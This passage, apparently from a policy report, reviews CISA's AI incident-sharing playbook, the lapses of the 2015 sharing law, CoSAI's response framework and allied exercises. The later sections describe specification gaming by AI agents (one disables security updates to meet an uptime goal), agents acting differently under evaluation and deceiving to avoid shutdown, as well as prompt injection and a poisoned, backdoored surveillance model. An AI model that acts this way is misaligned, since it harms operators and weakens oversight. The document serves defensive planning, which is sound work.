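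The example is also an easy one. PromptRiskDB lists the case as an exercise, and the attacker handed over his method and results, so there was nobody to trace and little to conceal. It's less clear that the case meets CISA's definition. Whether Stumpp acted "without lawful authority" depends on whether the operators permitted such tests, and the public records do not mention permission. Information Security Media Group reported that CISA urges organisations in the playbook to adopt vulnerability disclosure policies, so that researchers know which tests are allowed and where to report their findings.

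### What CISA does with a report

CISA first sorts the information by urgency and relevance, then combines it with other reports and checks it. During analysis, CISA removes identifying details and adds context, which it calls enrichment. For example, an analyst may find that an internet address in the report also appeared in an attack on a bank. Where useful, CISA goes back to the partner or brings others into the discussion. It may then issue a publication or a private warning, or take some other defensive action. It may share the results with companies, federal, state, local and tribal bodies, and foreign partners, within the limits of the Traffic Light Protocol label.

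Spam-A-Less is the clearest example of the benefit of combining reports. If one customer complains that certain messages get through, the cause is probably a normal weakness of mail filters, but reports from five customers in different industries of messages with the same odd feature point to the vendor or its training data. None of the five could have seen the pattern alone. CISA could also approach the vendor without naming the customers, which removes one reason for them to stay silent. The arrangement depends on enough customers reporting, and the playbook gives no figure or date that CISA could use to judge whether it is working.

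Enhanced coordination is CISA's term for the more intensive level of cooperation. At the routine level, partners pass information to CISA and CISA sends some of it on. At the enhanced level, CISA and its partners act on a threat together, often simultaneously. CISA lists eight kinds of action and notes that the list is open:

- share information that helps others detect and prevent the attack
- expose and disrupt the adversary's tactics and infrastructure
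- coordinate strategies against malicious infrastructure
- identify and notify victims
- share detection capabilities
- produce and distribute threat intelligence
- offer services and contacts proactively
- assess evolving threats with responsive engagements

*Improving Communication Between Government and Industry Leaders*, by the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, gives more concrete examples of these actions, such as blocking internet domains, issuing alerts and coordinating the responses of the organisations involved. CISA chooses among the actions as the situation develops.

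Two more case studies in the playbook, on Clearview AI and PyTorch, help show when each level is appropriate. Clearview AI sells facial recognition to police forces. In 2020 a security researcher found that the company had misconfigured the server that stored its source code, so anyone could register an account and log in. The code contained keys to further storage, including copies of the company's apps. Only Clearview AI was at fault, and it could fix the problem alone by changing a setting and replacing the keys, so routine sharing is enough for such a case. Clearview AI would report what happened, CISA would remove the company's name, and other AI companies would check their own servers.

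PyTorch is a free software library that a large share of AI developers use to build and train models. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software, giving it the same name as a component of PyTorch's test version. For about five days, people who installed the test version on Linux computers with the usual tool got the attacker's package. It collected information about the machine, along with files such as login keys, and sent them to a domain the attacker controlled. PyTorch's maintainers could remove the component and publish a warning, but they had no list of everyone who had installed it. The operators of the index could delete the package, network companies could block the domain, and security firms could tell customers what traces to look for. Most of CISA's eight actions would have been useful in this incident.

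The boundary between the two levels is less clear in practice. If a criminal had found Clearview AI's keys before the researcher did, police forces and the people in the company's database might have needed warnings, and a routine case would have come to involve many organisations. The playbook has no test for when a case should move from one level to the other, so CISA has to use its judgement at the time.

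### Which information the 2015 law protects

CISA offers companies legal protection along with the practical benefits. The protection comes from the 2015 information-sharing law, as it stood when the playbook appeared. Under that law a company may share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" for a cybersecurity purpose, notwithstanding any other law, so long as it meets certain requirements. CISA lists the main protections in its fact sheet:

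- The company does not waive legal privilege, such as the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice.
- Its proprietary information keeps its protection.
- The public cannot obtain the material through federal freedom-of-information requests, or through state and local ones if the company shares it with those governments.
- Regulators may not use the material in enforcement.
- The company has protection from liability for information that it shares through a process run by the Department of Homeland Security.

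That last protection has a narrower basis than the others, so a company relying on it should check that its chosen channel is part of the department's process.

CISA states that the law covers only cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a vulnerability, a method of exploiting it or the harm that an incident caused. A defensive measure detects, prevents or mitigates a threat. Alston & Bird's *CISA Releases the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* also points out that information about AI gets no special treatment and has to qualify under one of the two terms.

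Stumpp's prompts would very likely qualify as indicators, since they describe a method of exploiting a vulnerability. The prompt filter could qualify as a defensive measure. The checklist also includes a model's architecture, training dataset and hardware configuration, which qualify only where someone needs them to understand the threat. For Spam-A-Less, the poisoned dataset is probably part of the threat, while the rest of the vendor's training data is a trade secret with no evident bearing on it. The checklist in the fact sheet does not mark which entries the law is likely to protect, so the reporter has to sort them, probably with a lawyer, in the first days of an incident.

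The law requires companies to remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. This may take minutes for a conventional report, which consists largely of internet addresses and file signatures. Chatbot logs take more work because they can contain names and details of illnesses or family quarrels next to the hostile prompt, and someone has to read them before they leave the company.

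CISA's wish for early reports also fits poorly with the limits. A company that reports early is less likely to know whether it has found an attack or just a model behaving oddly. Odd behaviour that suggests a vulnerability can still be an indicator, but a report about a model that performs badly for unknown reasons is much less certain to qualify, and a cautious lawyer may advise waiting.

### A sharing guide with the name of a playbook

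CISA announced the project in June 2024 as the "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" and said it would help government, industry and foreign partners coordinate their responses to incidents. The published title omits "incident", but a quotation from Omar Santos of Cisco in CISA's January press release still uses the old name.

The new title is accurate. A playbook usually sets out who does what and who tells whom, and CISA's document covers who tells whom at length but has very little on who does what. It assigns no roles within the organisation under attack, sets no deadlines and gives no containment steps. Its checklist has four grades of harm, from negligible to severe, but none of them triggers a response. The playbook would help the hospital's IT manager write a good report to JCDC after the vendor's confession, but she would not learn from it who may switch off the X-ray tool,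 how to preserve the altered version as evidence, or what the radiologists should do in the meantime.

The playbook differs less from ordinary cybersecurity practice than the players who spoke to Axios in June 2024 had expected. Of the checklist's 59 entries, ten mention AI, models, prompts, or AI agents and assistants. Most of the others could appear in a report on any intrusion, and a few, such as changes to file extensions, come from malware analysis. Among the playbook's cases, only MathGPT involved an attack on a model's behaviour. Clearview AI left a server open and PyTorch's users installed a counterfeit package, both familiar security failures that happened to affect AI developers.

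The ten entries are useful, though. A security team that has never handled such an attack may not think to record the model's version, the outside systems the model could reach or the exact wording of a hostile prompt, and nobody else can reproduce the attack without these details. Still, the usual form with some additions is roughly what one would expect if existing procedures can absorb AI, as one participant wrote in *Thoughts*.

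There is a good case for limiting the playbook to information sharing. CISA cannot order private companies to follow a response procedure, and companies that want one need it to fit their own staff and systems. NIST's incident response guidance likewise leaves detailed procedures to each organisation. Containment also differs greatly between AI products. MathGPT's operators could replace a key in minutes, while the vendor of a poisoned filter may have to retrain it. One set of steps for both would be either very long or too vague to use.

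People in the field had already identified information sharing as a gap. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a report on a workshop of specialists from industry, government and research, found no trusted, specialised forum where organisations could exchange information about AI incidents with legal protection. Several participants wanted regular exchanges but described bureaucratic, policy and cultural barriers. Most of what was publicly known about AI vulnerabilities came from academics, security companies and firms' tests of their own systems. The report suggested that organisations may lack the ability to notice real attacks, and perhaps the incentive to disclose them. A standard form and a named recipient address the first practical obstacle, not knowing what to send or where, but add little incentive to disclose.

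CISA could have given companies more reason to report by accepting obligations of its own. The playbook describes what CISA may do with a report but sets no deadline for a reply, so a company that has its best analyst spend a morning on a report during an attack cannot know when, or whether, it will hear back. CISA could have promised to acknowledge every report within a day and later tell the reporter what came of it. This would have required staff but no new law. The playbook could also have included a half-page of questions for organisations to settle in advance, beginning with who may shut a system down. That would have helped readers, most likely at small organisations, whom the title leads to expect a playbook for their own use.

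Early reactions were mostly positive. An op-ed in CyberScoop praised the playbook's checklist and its mechanisms for coordinating federal, private and foreign partners, and advised organisations to become familiar with the existing practices before anyone revised them. Dark Reading's *CISA's AI Playbook Pushes For More Information Sharing* (2025) described the playbook as an attempt at "a unified approach" to handling AI-related threats and noted that sharing was voluntary. Both pieces appeared before companies could have had much experience with the playbook, so neither could judge its results.

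Lawyers at FMG Law expect voluntary sharing with CISA to help companies protect themselves, and think it may become an industry best practice, comparable to cooperating with law enforcement after a breach. If they are right, companies could face some pressure to follow the playbook even though it describes sharing as voluntary. Courts and insurers consider common industry practice when they judge whether a company took reasonable care, so a company that never reported anything might have to explain why.

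Other critics had more doubts about JCDC than about the playbook. Experts had earlier told Information Security Media Group that JCDC, with over 300 member organisations in 12 critical infrastructure sectors, had an uncertain mission and lacked a platform for working together. The missing platform matters for the playbook, under which JCDC partners report mainly by email. Email is adequate for a first warning but clumsy for running an incident like PyTorch's, where dozens of organisations need the same changing list of technical traces and some should see only part of it.

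*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published eighteen months after the playbook, still describes a gap in information sharing among developers of the most advanced AI. It calls for a move beyond "high-level promises of cooperation" to lasting systems with legal clarity and day-to-day operations. It suggests a dedicated body, perhaps modelled on information-sharing centres in other industries, such as the water industry's WaterISAC. The body would need rules on membership, funding and decisions, and different levels of access for different members. These access levels resemble the finer rules on recipients that *Thoughts* favoured after the exercise in Reston.

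The agenda also proposes technical methods that would let a company share details of an incident without exposing its model or sensitive operations. Under the playbook, CISA removes identifying details only after it receives the report, so the company must first trust CISA with the full version. This does little harm to a company worried about competitors, but one worried mainly about the government can protect itself only by leaving details out or not sending the report.

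## The playbook's legal and institutional footing since 2025

When CISA released the playbook, it promised regular updates and asked JCDC partners to build the playbook into their own procedures and email back comments. As of late November 2026, 22 months after the release, no second edition appears to be public. Organisations that use the playbook are therefore relying on arrangements from January 2025, when CISA was fully staffed. Since then, the legal protection for their reports under the 2015 information-sharing law, CISA's capacity to analyse those reports and JCDC's capacity to bring partners together have all weakened.

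### Two lapses in the 2015 law

Congress passed the 2015 law with a ten-year limit, so the playbook appeared less than nine months before the protections it describes were due to expire. Congress has since extended the law three times, each time by less than a year, and it has lapsed twice, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

| Expiry date | What followed |
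|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The law lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown |
| 30 January 2026 | It lapsed again, until Congress extended it to September |
| 30 September 2026 | Congress extended it beforehand, in a stopgap funding bill |
| 11 December 2026 | Still the expiry date in late November |

The latest extension passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*. It was part of a bill to keep the whole government open, so the votes are weak evidence of support for the law itself. A long renewal has stalled because Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security committee, insists that it include a free speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

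The House has put a ten-year renewal of the cyber sharing law into its version of the annual defence bill. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep it there, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House text would also add a definition of AI to the law and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity. The latter provision concerns defenders' tools, not reports about attacks on AI systems.

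During a lapse in the information-sharing law, a company can still email CISA, but it loses the permission to share "notwithstanding any other law" and the protections that go with it. Suppose a bank notices odd messages getting through its spam filter, Spam-A-Less, and sends CISA a completed checklist with samples of customers' email. With the law in force, the bank's lawyers check that the samples qualify as threat indicators and that someone has removed unrelated personal details. Without it, they have to check the samples against every privacy statute and contract that might apply. The bank also loses the law's liability protection if a customer sues over the disclosure, and a regulator could cite the report as evidence that the bank chose its filter carelessly. If a journalist requests the document, CISA needs some other ground for withholding it. A Traffic Light Protocol label has no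 legal force, so it does not replace any of these protections.

Nobody appears to have published counts of reports during either lapse, so the damage is hard to measure. When the law first expired, experts warned that sharing would stop. Some companies said they would continue and others declined to say, according to FDD (2026). The short extensions probably harm routine sharing more than emergency reports. A company in the middle of an attack may call CISA without its lawyers' approval, but a standing arrangement to send monthly observations needs that approval in advance. Lawyers have less reason to give it when the protections may expire in ten weeks.

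### Fewer people at CISA

Roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of CISA's workforce, left in the first months of President Trump's second term. International Business Times UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* adds, citing an internal memo, that virtually all of the senior officials also left. According to Bhakta's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (2026), the dismissed probationary staff included red team members, who simulate attacks to find weaknesses.

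The administration has since sent mixed signals about CISA's staffing. Its budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut about $700 million and some 900 jobs, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. In June 2026, the same month it announced those cuts, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that CISA probably needed around 600 more employees. On 25 November the White House announced that the agency had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected to hire over 400 more. Figures cited at a congressional hearing six days earlier showed that CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. If that count already included the 200 recruits, the next 400 would make up less than half of the shortfall.

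Sorting and analysing reports as the playbook describes takes a lot of labour. CISA has not said how many AI reports it has received, so outsiders cannot tell whether the staff cuts slowed this work or whether there was little of it to do. Clayton Romans of JCDC thought the Reston exercise had taught companies and government whom to call, but with a third of the staff gone, some of those contacts have presumably left.

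CISA's new strategy, published on 26 October 2026, leaves the playbook's place unclear. The agency will begin reviewing its core services within 60 days and report on progress within a year, but it has not identified which services it will scale back, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026). The strategy covers exercises but gives AI little attention.

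### JCDC without most of its contractors

JCDC lost contractors in July 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security failed to renew a contract with the technology firm ICF in time. One of three anonymous sources told Cybersecurity Dive that the collaborative "went from 100-plus ICF contractors to 10", and another confirmed that more than 100 had gone. The loss matters beyond AI because JCDC is, according to CISA's *JCDC FAQs*, the government's focal point for joint cyber defence planning across industries.

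CISA doesn't appear to have run a third AI tabletop or published anything further from JCDC.AI. The federal government still holds tabletops. In October 2026 Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, said that the council of agency security chiefs was preparing its second government-wide exercise on incident response, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*. He did not describe it as an AI exercise, and because it is for agency security chiefs, it would not rehearse the calls between companies and government that JCDC.AI practised.

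The legal protection for such joint discussions has also become uncertain. The 2015 law protects the sharing of threat data, while a separate body, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, used to protect discussions between the government and several companies. In the summer of 2026, CISA set up a successor framework, ANCHOR-CI, which may operate for an initial two years (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). In February, before the launch, FDD had noted that companies did not know whether the successor would give them the same legal protection. A company's lawyers would want to know this before letting staff discuss its handling of a breach in front of competitors.

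On 12 November, the White House's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relayed a Reuters story. CISA was not a member of the task force as of 2 November, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

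### What the AI Action Plan asked for

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. Its passage on the government's capacity to respond to AI incidents recommends actions but sets no deadlines. One recommendation was for NIST to work with industry to account for AI in standards, response frameworks and the equipment of response teams. NIST held a workshop on this in May 2026.

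Another recommendation was to revise the two playbooks that CISA wrote for federal agencies in 2021. The revised versions would cover AI systems and require an agency's security chief to consult its chief AI officer, its senior privacy official and NIST's AI centre, among others. This was promising because the 2021 playbooks contain the response steps that the AI playbook lacks. No revised edition appears to have come out.

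The plan also proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about threats to AI security with critical infrastructure industries. The water industry has a centre of this kind, WaterISAC. The AI centre could have given AI developers and their customers their own channel, separate from JCDC's broad membership. It doesn't appear to have opened either.

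The administration instead set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse launched on 14 July 2026 under an executive order that Trump signed in June. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) run it with volunteer companies. AI models can now find software flaws faster than the software's owners can fix them. Gold Eagle collects reports of these flaws, checks them, removes duplicates and passes them to the software's makers to patch, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

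Gold Eagle mainly covers flaws that AI finds, while the playbook covers attacks on AI. They overlap in a case like MathGPT, whose flaw was in ordinary software that a programmer can repair. The Spam-A-Less case fits Gold Eagle poorly because the poisoned filter has no faulty code to patch.

The clearinghouse has the same legal weakness as the playbook. In July, industry associations wrote to House leaders that the administration considered Gold Eagle dependent on the 2015 law and "fundamentally at risk" if Congress let the law expire.

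### Mandatory reporting, still pending

A legal duty to report would make the incentives matter less. Congress created one in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), but it does not apply until CISA issues a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). It then missed its own target of September 2026. The final text went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 11 November (MeriTalk, *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, 2026). *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, a 2026 article by lawyers in the National Law Review, gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Until then, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

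Under the proposal, a covered organisation must report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports CISA's estimate that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 industries. The proposal's definition of an incident shares the phrase "without lawful authority" with the playbook's, so it raises the same doubt about whether an AI agent's misuse of access its owner gave it counts as an incident.

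Under the rule, the incident at the hospital with the tampered X-ray tool would probably count as substantial if the tool had misfiled many urgent scans. The criteria include a serious loss of integrity and a serious effect on safety, which CISA had left out of the AI playbook. The reporting period would start when the hospital reasonably believed an incident had occurred, perhaps on the day of the vendor's email, and the hospital would depend on the vendor for most of the facts. Mondaq's lawyers advise companies to review their vendor arrangements for this reason. They also recommend a tabletop exercise, ideally run under outside counsel to help keep it privileged. The advice is sensible for each company, but it means that others will rarely learn what such exercises reveal.

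CISA improved its voluntary form in the meantime. The version of 9 November has more detailed questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. It also uses terms from MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, so that analysts can match reports more easily. MeriTalk's account of the form mentions no questions specific to AI systems.

### CISA's own missing playbook

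In May 2026 CISA had to respond to an incident of its own. A contractor had copied agency code to a personal account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and left the files public. They included administrator credentials for CISA's systems on Amazon's government cloud. GitGuardian (2026), a company that scans public code for leaked passwords and keys, found 844 megabytes of CISA-related data on 14 May. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that credentials had been exposed for almost six months.

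The agency described its response in a 9 July post, reprinted in HSToday's *Lessons from CISA's Recent Cyber Incident*. Staff took the files offline and kept a copy as evidence, shut down the development environment, and replaced the credentials in every environment where the contractor was an administrator. Their logs showed no use of the leaked credentials outside CISA's own environments. But CISA "had missed creating a GitHub/Cloud playbook" and had to write one early in the incident. Replacing the keys also took longer than expected because CISA's systems connect to many federal and industry partners' systems.

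The post does not include how many hours this took, and the outcome was good, so the case does not prove that an organisation without a playbook will fail. But staff did lose time at the start of the incident, when an attacker holding the keys could have done the most with them. CISA had reason to play down the gap, which makes its admission more credible. A facilitator could have found the gap beforehand in a tabletop exercise, simply by announcing that a contractor had published the agency's cloud keys and asking which procedure applied.

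Guillaume Valadon, the GitGuardian researcher, had trouble reaching CISA. He sent nine notification emails without an answer, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). He also tried the platform CISA runs for reporting flaws in other people's products, but the warning got through only when a reporter asked the agency about the files. CISA conceded that its reporting channels "were not well defined".

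Six days after the post, CISA and four allied agencies advised software vendors to acknowledge a researcher's report within a stated time, ideally two or three business days. CISA did not promise in the AI playbook to acknowledge companies' reports within a stated time.

### CoSAI's response framework

CISA lacked response steps for a particular kind of incident, and its AI playbook does not supply them for attacks on AI. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group hosted by the standards organisation OASIS Open, has tried to do so in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0*, dated 27 October 2025. The framework is about twice as long as CISA's playbook and covers the work inside the affected organisation.

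CoSAI's guidance covers most of what the hospital's IT manager could not learn from CISA. Its sample table of roles makes an incident commander accountable for the decision to switch off a model and an AI engineer responsible for carrying it out, after consulting the lawyers and telling the communications staff. It advises teams to copy the model and its data before they contain the incident, and to keep the raw outputs, since a model may not give the same answer twice. It offers the radiologists who must work without the tool little beyond general advice to activate an alternative system.

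The containment advice depends on the system's design. For a chatbot with a memory, the team resets the memory and purges the conversation history. For a system that looks up documents before it answers, the team quarantines the sources. For an agent, the team disables its tools. The advice to make copies first matters most for the chatbot, because a hasty reset would erase the planted instruction that investigators need to find.

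CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletops with rotating scenarios. It also recommends technical drills in which staff contain a simulated incident, restore the system and measure how long it takes. The drills would produce evidence that four hours of discussion in Reston could not. An outside review would still be useful, because the framework contains little evidence that its procedures have worked in a real AI incident. Four of its five case studies concern attack techniques from research, and the fifth is the data breach at the bank Capital One, a failure of cloud security.

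Its scope is also uneven. The opening list of incident types includes bias and drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change). An X-ray tool that starts missing tumours after the hospital buys a new scanner would therefore count as an incident, though it would not under CISA's definition. Yet the response plan covers only language models and systems built on them, which excludes an image classifier like this one. The hospital could still use the plan's roles and its advice on evidence.

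CoSAI cannot replace the reporting channel. A company that fully follows CoSAI's framework still needs someone to notice when other customers have the same problem, and an industry group cannot grant legal protection for the report.

The framework names a type of incident that CISA's definition handles badly. Its "Rogue Agentic AI" entry covers agents that take unexpected actions, with or without an attacker, and gives the mild example of one that closes a curtain when the user says thanks. But all six sample playbooks deal with attacks, such as poisoned training data or instructions planted in an agent's memory. An operator whose agent exceeded its instructions on its own would find general advice to disable the agent's tools and tighten its permissions, but no worked procedure.

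## Exercises and response guidance in allied governments

Two allied bodies, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, contributed to CISA's playbook. Both have since published advice on AI agents, which use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The NCSC does not appear to have published its own AI exercise. Detailed records exist for a French exercise and for three that Britain's AI Security Institute developed with two research organisations. Attackers target AI systems in the French exercise, while criminals use an AI system as a tool in the other three.

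### A poisoned model at an airport

On 11 February 2025, four weeks after CISA released its playbook, France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, ran a tabletop exercise at Campus Cyber, a site near Paris that security companies share with public bodies. France was then hosting the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on AI policy. According to ANSSI's report on the exercise, *AI & Cyber* (2025), more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, and 70 companies were involved. ANSSI's earlier figure of nearly 250 participants probably included the 50 facilitators and observers.

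ANSSI thought that AI specialists and security specialists did not work together enough, so it spread both groups evenly across the rooms, along with manufacturers and crisis managers. Two facilitators led each room, one with a background in crisis management and the other in AI security. They revealed the scenario through injects, each with discussion questions, such as what the players' own organisations would do first.

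ANSSI's published scenario has two strands, which share a fictional AI supplier. In the first, the supplier offers a free, open-source model that summarises email and searches documents. Researchers publicly disclose a flaw in the model. Criminals then use prompt injection against it to extract confidential files from the ordinary business systems of several companies, including a financial firm.

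In the second strand, a state-sponsored group breaks into the supplier's network through targeted phishing and tampers with the training data of a model that analyses video surveillance. This gives the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. After an airport installs the model, the attackers show the cameras a certain symbol. The model starts to behave erratically and raises a false alarm, which eventually leads to the evacuation of the airport.

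The second strand resembles the Spam-A-Less thread in Reston because the customer sees the odd behaviour while the supplier holds the training data. The airport's problem is harder, though, because a backdoored model may pass every test until the attackers use it, whereas customers can collect examples of the spam that a poisoned mail filter lets through every week. Airport staff also can't ignore an alarm while they work out whether the model is at fault. The consequences include physical disruption and possibly danger to passengers, which CISA left to organisations' own emergency procedures.

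### What the players in France recommended

ANSSI published the players' answers in *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, which summarizes the discussion of each of the eleven questions. Their most concrete advice was that, right after an attack, staff should disconnect the affected system from the internet but leave it switched on to preserve evidence for investigators.

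The players doubted that suppliers could fix a model the way they patch other software. Many customers adapt a model by training it further on their own data, and an update may disrupt that work. The players suggested instead strengthening the filters around the model, temporarily replacing it, or sending customers a small adjustment to its parameters. They also noted that it can be hard to identify the word, phrase or other input that triggers a flaw. This would make replacement the safest choice at the airport, provided the new model was not trained on the same poisoned data.

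In its report, ANSSI also recommends that organisations include AI systems in their continuity plans and write manual procedures for critical processes. For the hospital with the tampered X-ray tool, this would mean agreeing beforehand how radiologists sort scans by hand. ANSSI has to leave the procedures themselves to each organisation, but its recommendation helps planners notice when one is missing.

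The players also noted that staff may not be able to tell an attack from a malfunction. They thought this was harder with AI than with other systems, and they wanted security staff and AI specialists to investigate together. A hospital can take the tool offline and save the evidence before it knows the cause. But it needs at least a good guess to decide whether to call the cybersecurity agency, and a reporting scheme that covers only attacks gives it a reason to wait.

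The summary contradicts itself on whether AI needs new crisis plans. Under the seventh question, it first reports that AI requires a significant overhaul of existing strategies, not just adaptation, then concludes that organisations need not rethink them in depth. Perhaps ANSSI merged notes from groups that disagreed. The agency's own report takes the second view, that existing crisis arrangements fully apply to AI as long as they include the people who run the AI systems. *Thoughts*, written by a participant after the Reston exercise, reaches much the same conclusion.

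ANSSI states that the recommendations commit neither the participants nor the organisers. They record what experienced people thought after an afternoon's discussion, so they are useful for writing a plan. They are weaker evidence of readiness, because the summary does not show where players got stuck or gave incompatible answers.

### Criminals with a government-backed model

The three other exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, were for senior officials and dealt with the misuse of AI. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. The research organisation RAND Europe developed the exercises with the AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In each session, fifteen to twenty officials played members of a cabinet.

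In the scenario, criminals use a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government publicly supports and funds FlowGPT's developer, and in the first of two turns it can pressure the developer. In the second, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safety constraints. This model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it, and the government has no comparable leverage over it.

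In the scenario, nobody attacks FlowGPT itself, so the crisis would probably fall outside CISA's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident. Each of the criminals' victims could still report an ordinary cyberattack. The officials faced questions that no victim could answer, such as whether to act against a company the state had promoted, and whether to share intelligence only with close allies or also with possible adversaries.

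Shamir and colleagues found that the officials lost time arguing over how serious the situation was, because nobody had settled beforehand when an AI incident counts as a national crisis. The officials also had no independent way to evaluate the model and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was, so they could not decide whom to help first. Participants preferred to give the most exposed organisations specific, practical information rather than issue broad public warnings or stay silent.

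Some of these results follow from the scenario's design. The planners made the state the developer's sponsor and then introduced an open-weight rival, so players in three countries predictably discussed both. The lack of a threshold is a stronger finding because it wasted time during play and would matter in almost any scenario. CISA's playbook also lacks a threshold between routine sharing and enhanced coordination.

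### How much the organisers published

ANSSI has been considerably more open than CISA. Its kit, available in English, includes the scenario, a facilitators' briefing, discussion questions, a player's guide and background information. A company can run the exercise without writing its own material, and can replace the airport's cameras with whatever AI system it uses. It should change some details in any case, because anyone can now download the facilitators' slides, which are marked "Do not distribute to the players".

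| Exercise | Part the AI system plays | What the organisers have published |
|---|---|---|
| Reston, June 2024 | Target | Scenario |
| San Francisco, September 2024 | Not public | No scenario, only that it concerned the financial sector |
| Campus Cyber, February 2025 | Target | Scenario, full exercise kit, summary of answers, recommendations |
| Germany, the Netherlands and France, report of July 2026 | Attackers' tool | Outline of the scenario, findings |

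The European Union's large Cyber Europe exercise is not in this table because the 2026 edition was about transport. More than 5,000 people took part, according to Pisonero Hernández's *EU tests Cybersecurity Reserve in joint exercise simulating cyberattacks on rail networks*. Players dealt with ransomware at transport authorities and ticketing services and with leaked passenger data. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, plans after-action reports that identify weaknesses, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. Neither CISA nor ANSSI has published an after-action report of that kind on an AI exercise.

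None of the exercises with a known scenario involves an AI system causing the crisis on its own. The airport's model misbehaves only because somebody tampered with it, and FlowGPT follows criminals' instructions. Allied governments have addressed unprompted misbehaviour mainly through written guidance.

### The joint guidance on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance it had written with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) addresses organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate AI agents. Its main advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access.

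The agencies sort the risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure (the connections among agents, tools and the outside world) and accountability. The section on behaviour includes several problems that can arise without an attacker. An agent may misread an ambiguous instruction. It may also achieve its goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, which is called specification gaming. In the agencies' example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible disables security updates because they require a restart.

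The agencies also warn that AI agents can behave differently when under evaluation, and that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception. An agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, or conceal a vulnerability instead of reporting it. Investigators therefore can't rely on the agent's own account of an incident. The agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs, and preventing agents from writing to those logs.

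Three of the guidance's five worked scenarios depend on an attacker, including the one for behaviour risks, in which a malicious insider asks an update agent to delete firewall logs along with its normal work. The agencies use the heading "Rogue agents" for agents that someone has compromised, for instance by stealing credentials or tampering with the supply chain. The Coalition for Secure AI uses nearly the same term for agents that take unexpected actions, with or without an attacker. An incident team that works with both documents should decide which meaning to use.

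The agencies say little about response. They tell organisations to develop and test procedures to "detect, contain and recover from agent compromise". That wording again suggests an attacker, but several of the controls they recommend would also help when there is none. Staff should be able to watch an agent live and interrupt it. Preset rules should automatically restrict its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and operators should be able to restore an earlier version that behaved well. A person should approve high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, and the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

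For investigations, the agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), which looks for causes in the whole system and not only in a single faulty part. In the example of the disabled updates, investigators would ask why the agent was able to change the update settings, why its goal did not mention security and why nobody noticed. CAST suits a misbehaving agent better than a search for an intruder's traces, but it does not tell staff what to do on the first day.

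The same example would make a good tabletop exercise without an attacker. In the first inject, an audit finds several hundred servers without recent security updates, and the players will probably start looking for an intruder. In the second, they learn from a log that the company's own agent switched the updates off. They then have to work out what else the agent may have changed to meet its target, and decide who may stop it, whether to restart all the servers during working hours, and whether to tell anyone outside the company. The agencies refer readers to CISA's AI playbook for cooperation on threats, but this case fits the playbook's definition of an incident poorly because the company had given the agent its access.

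### Later advice from Britain and Australia

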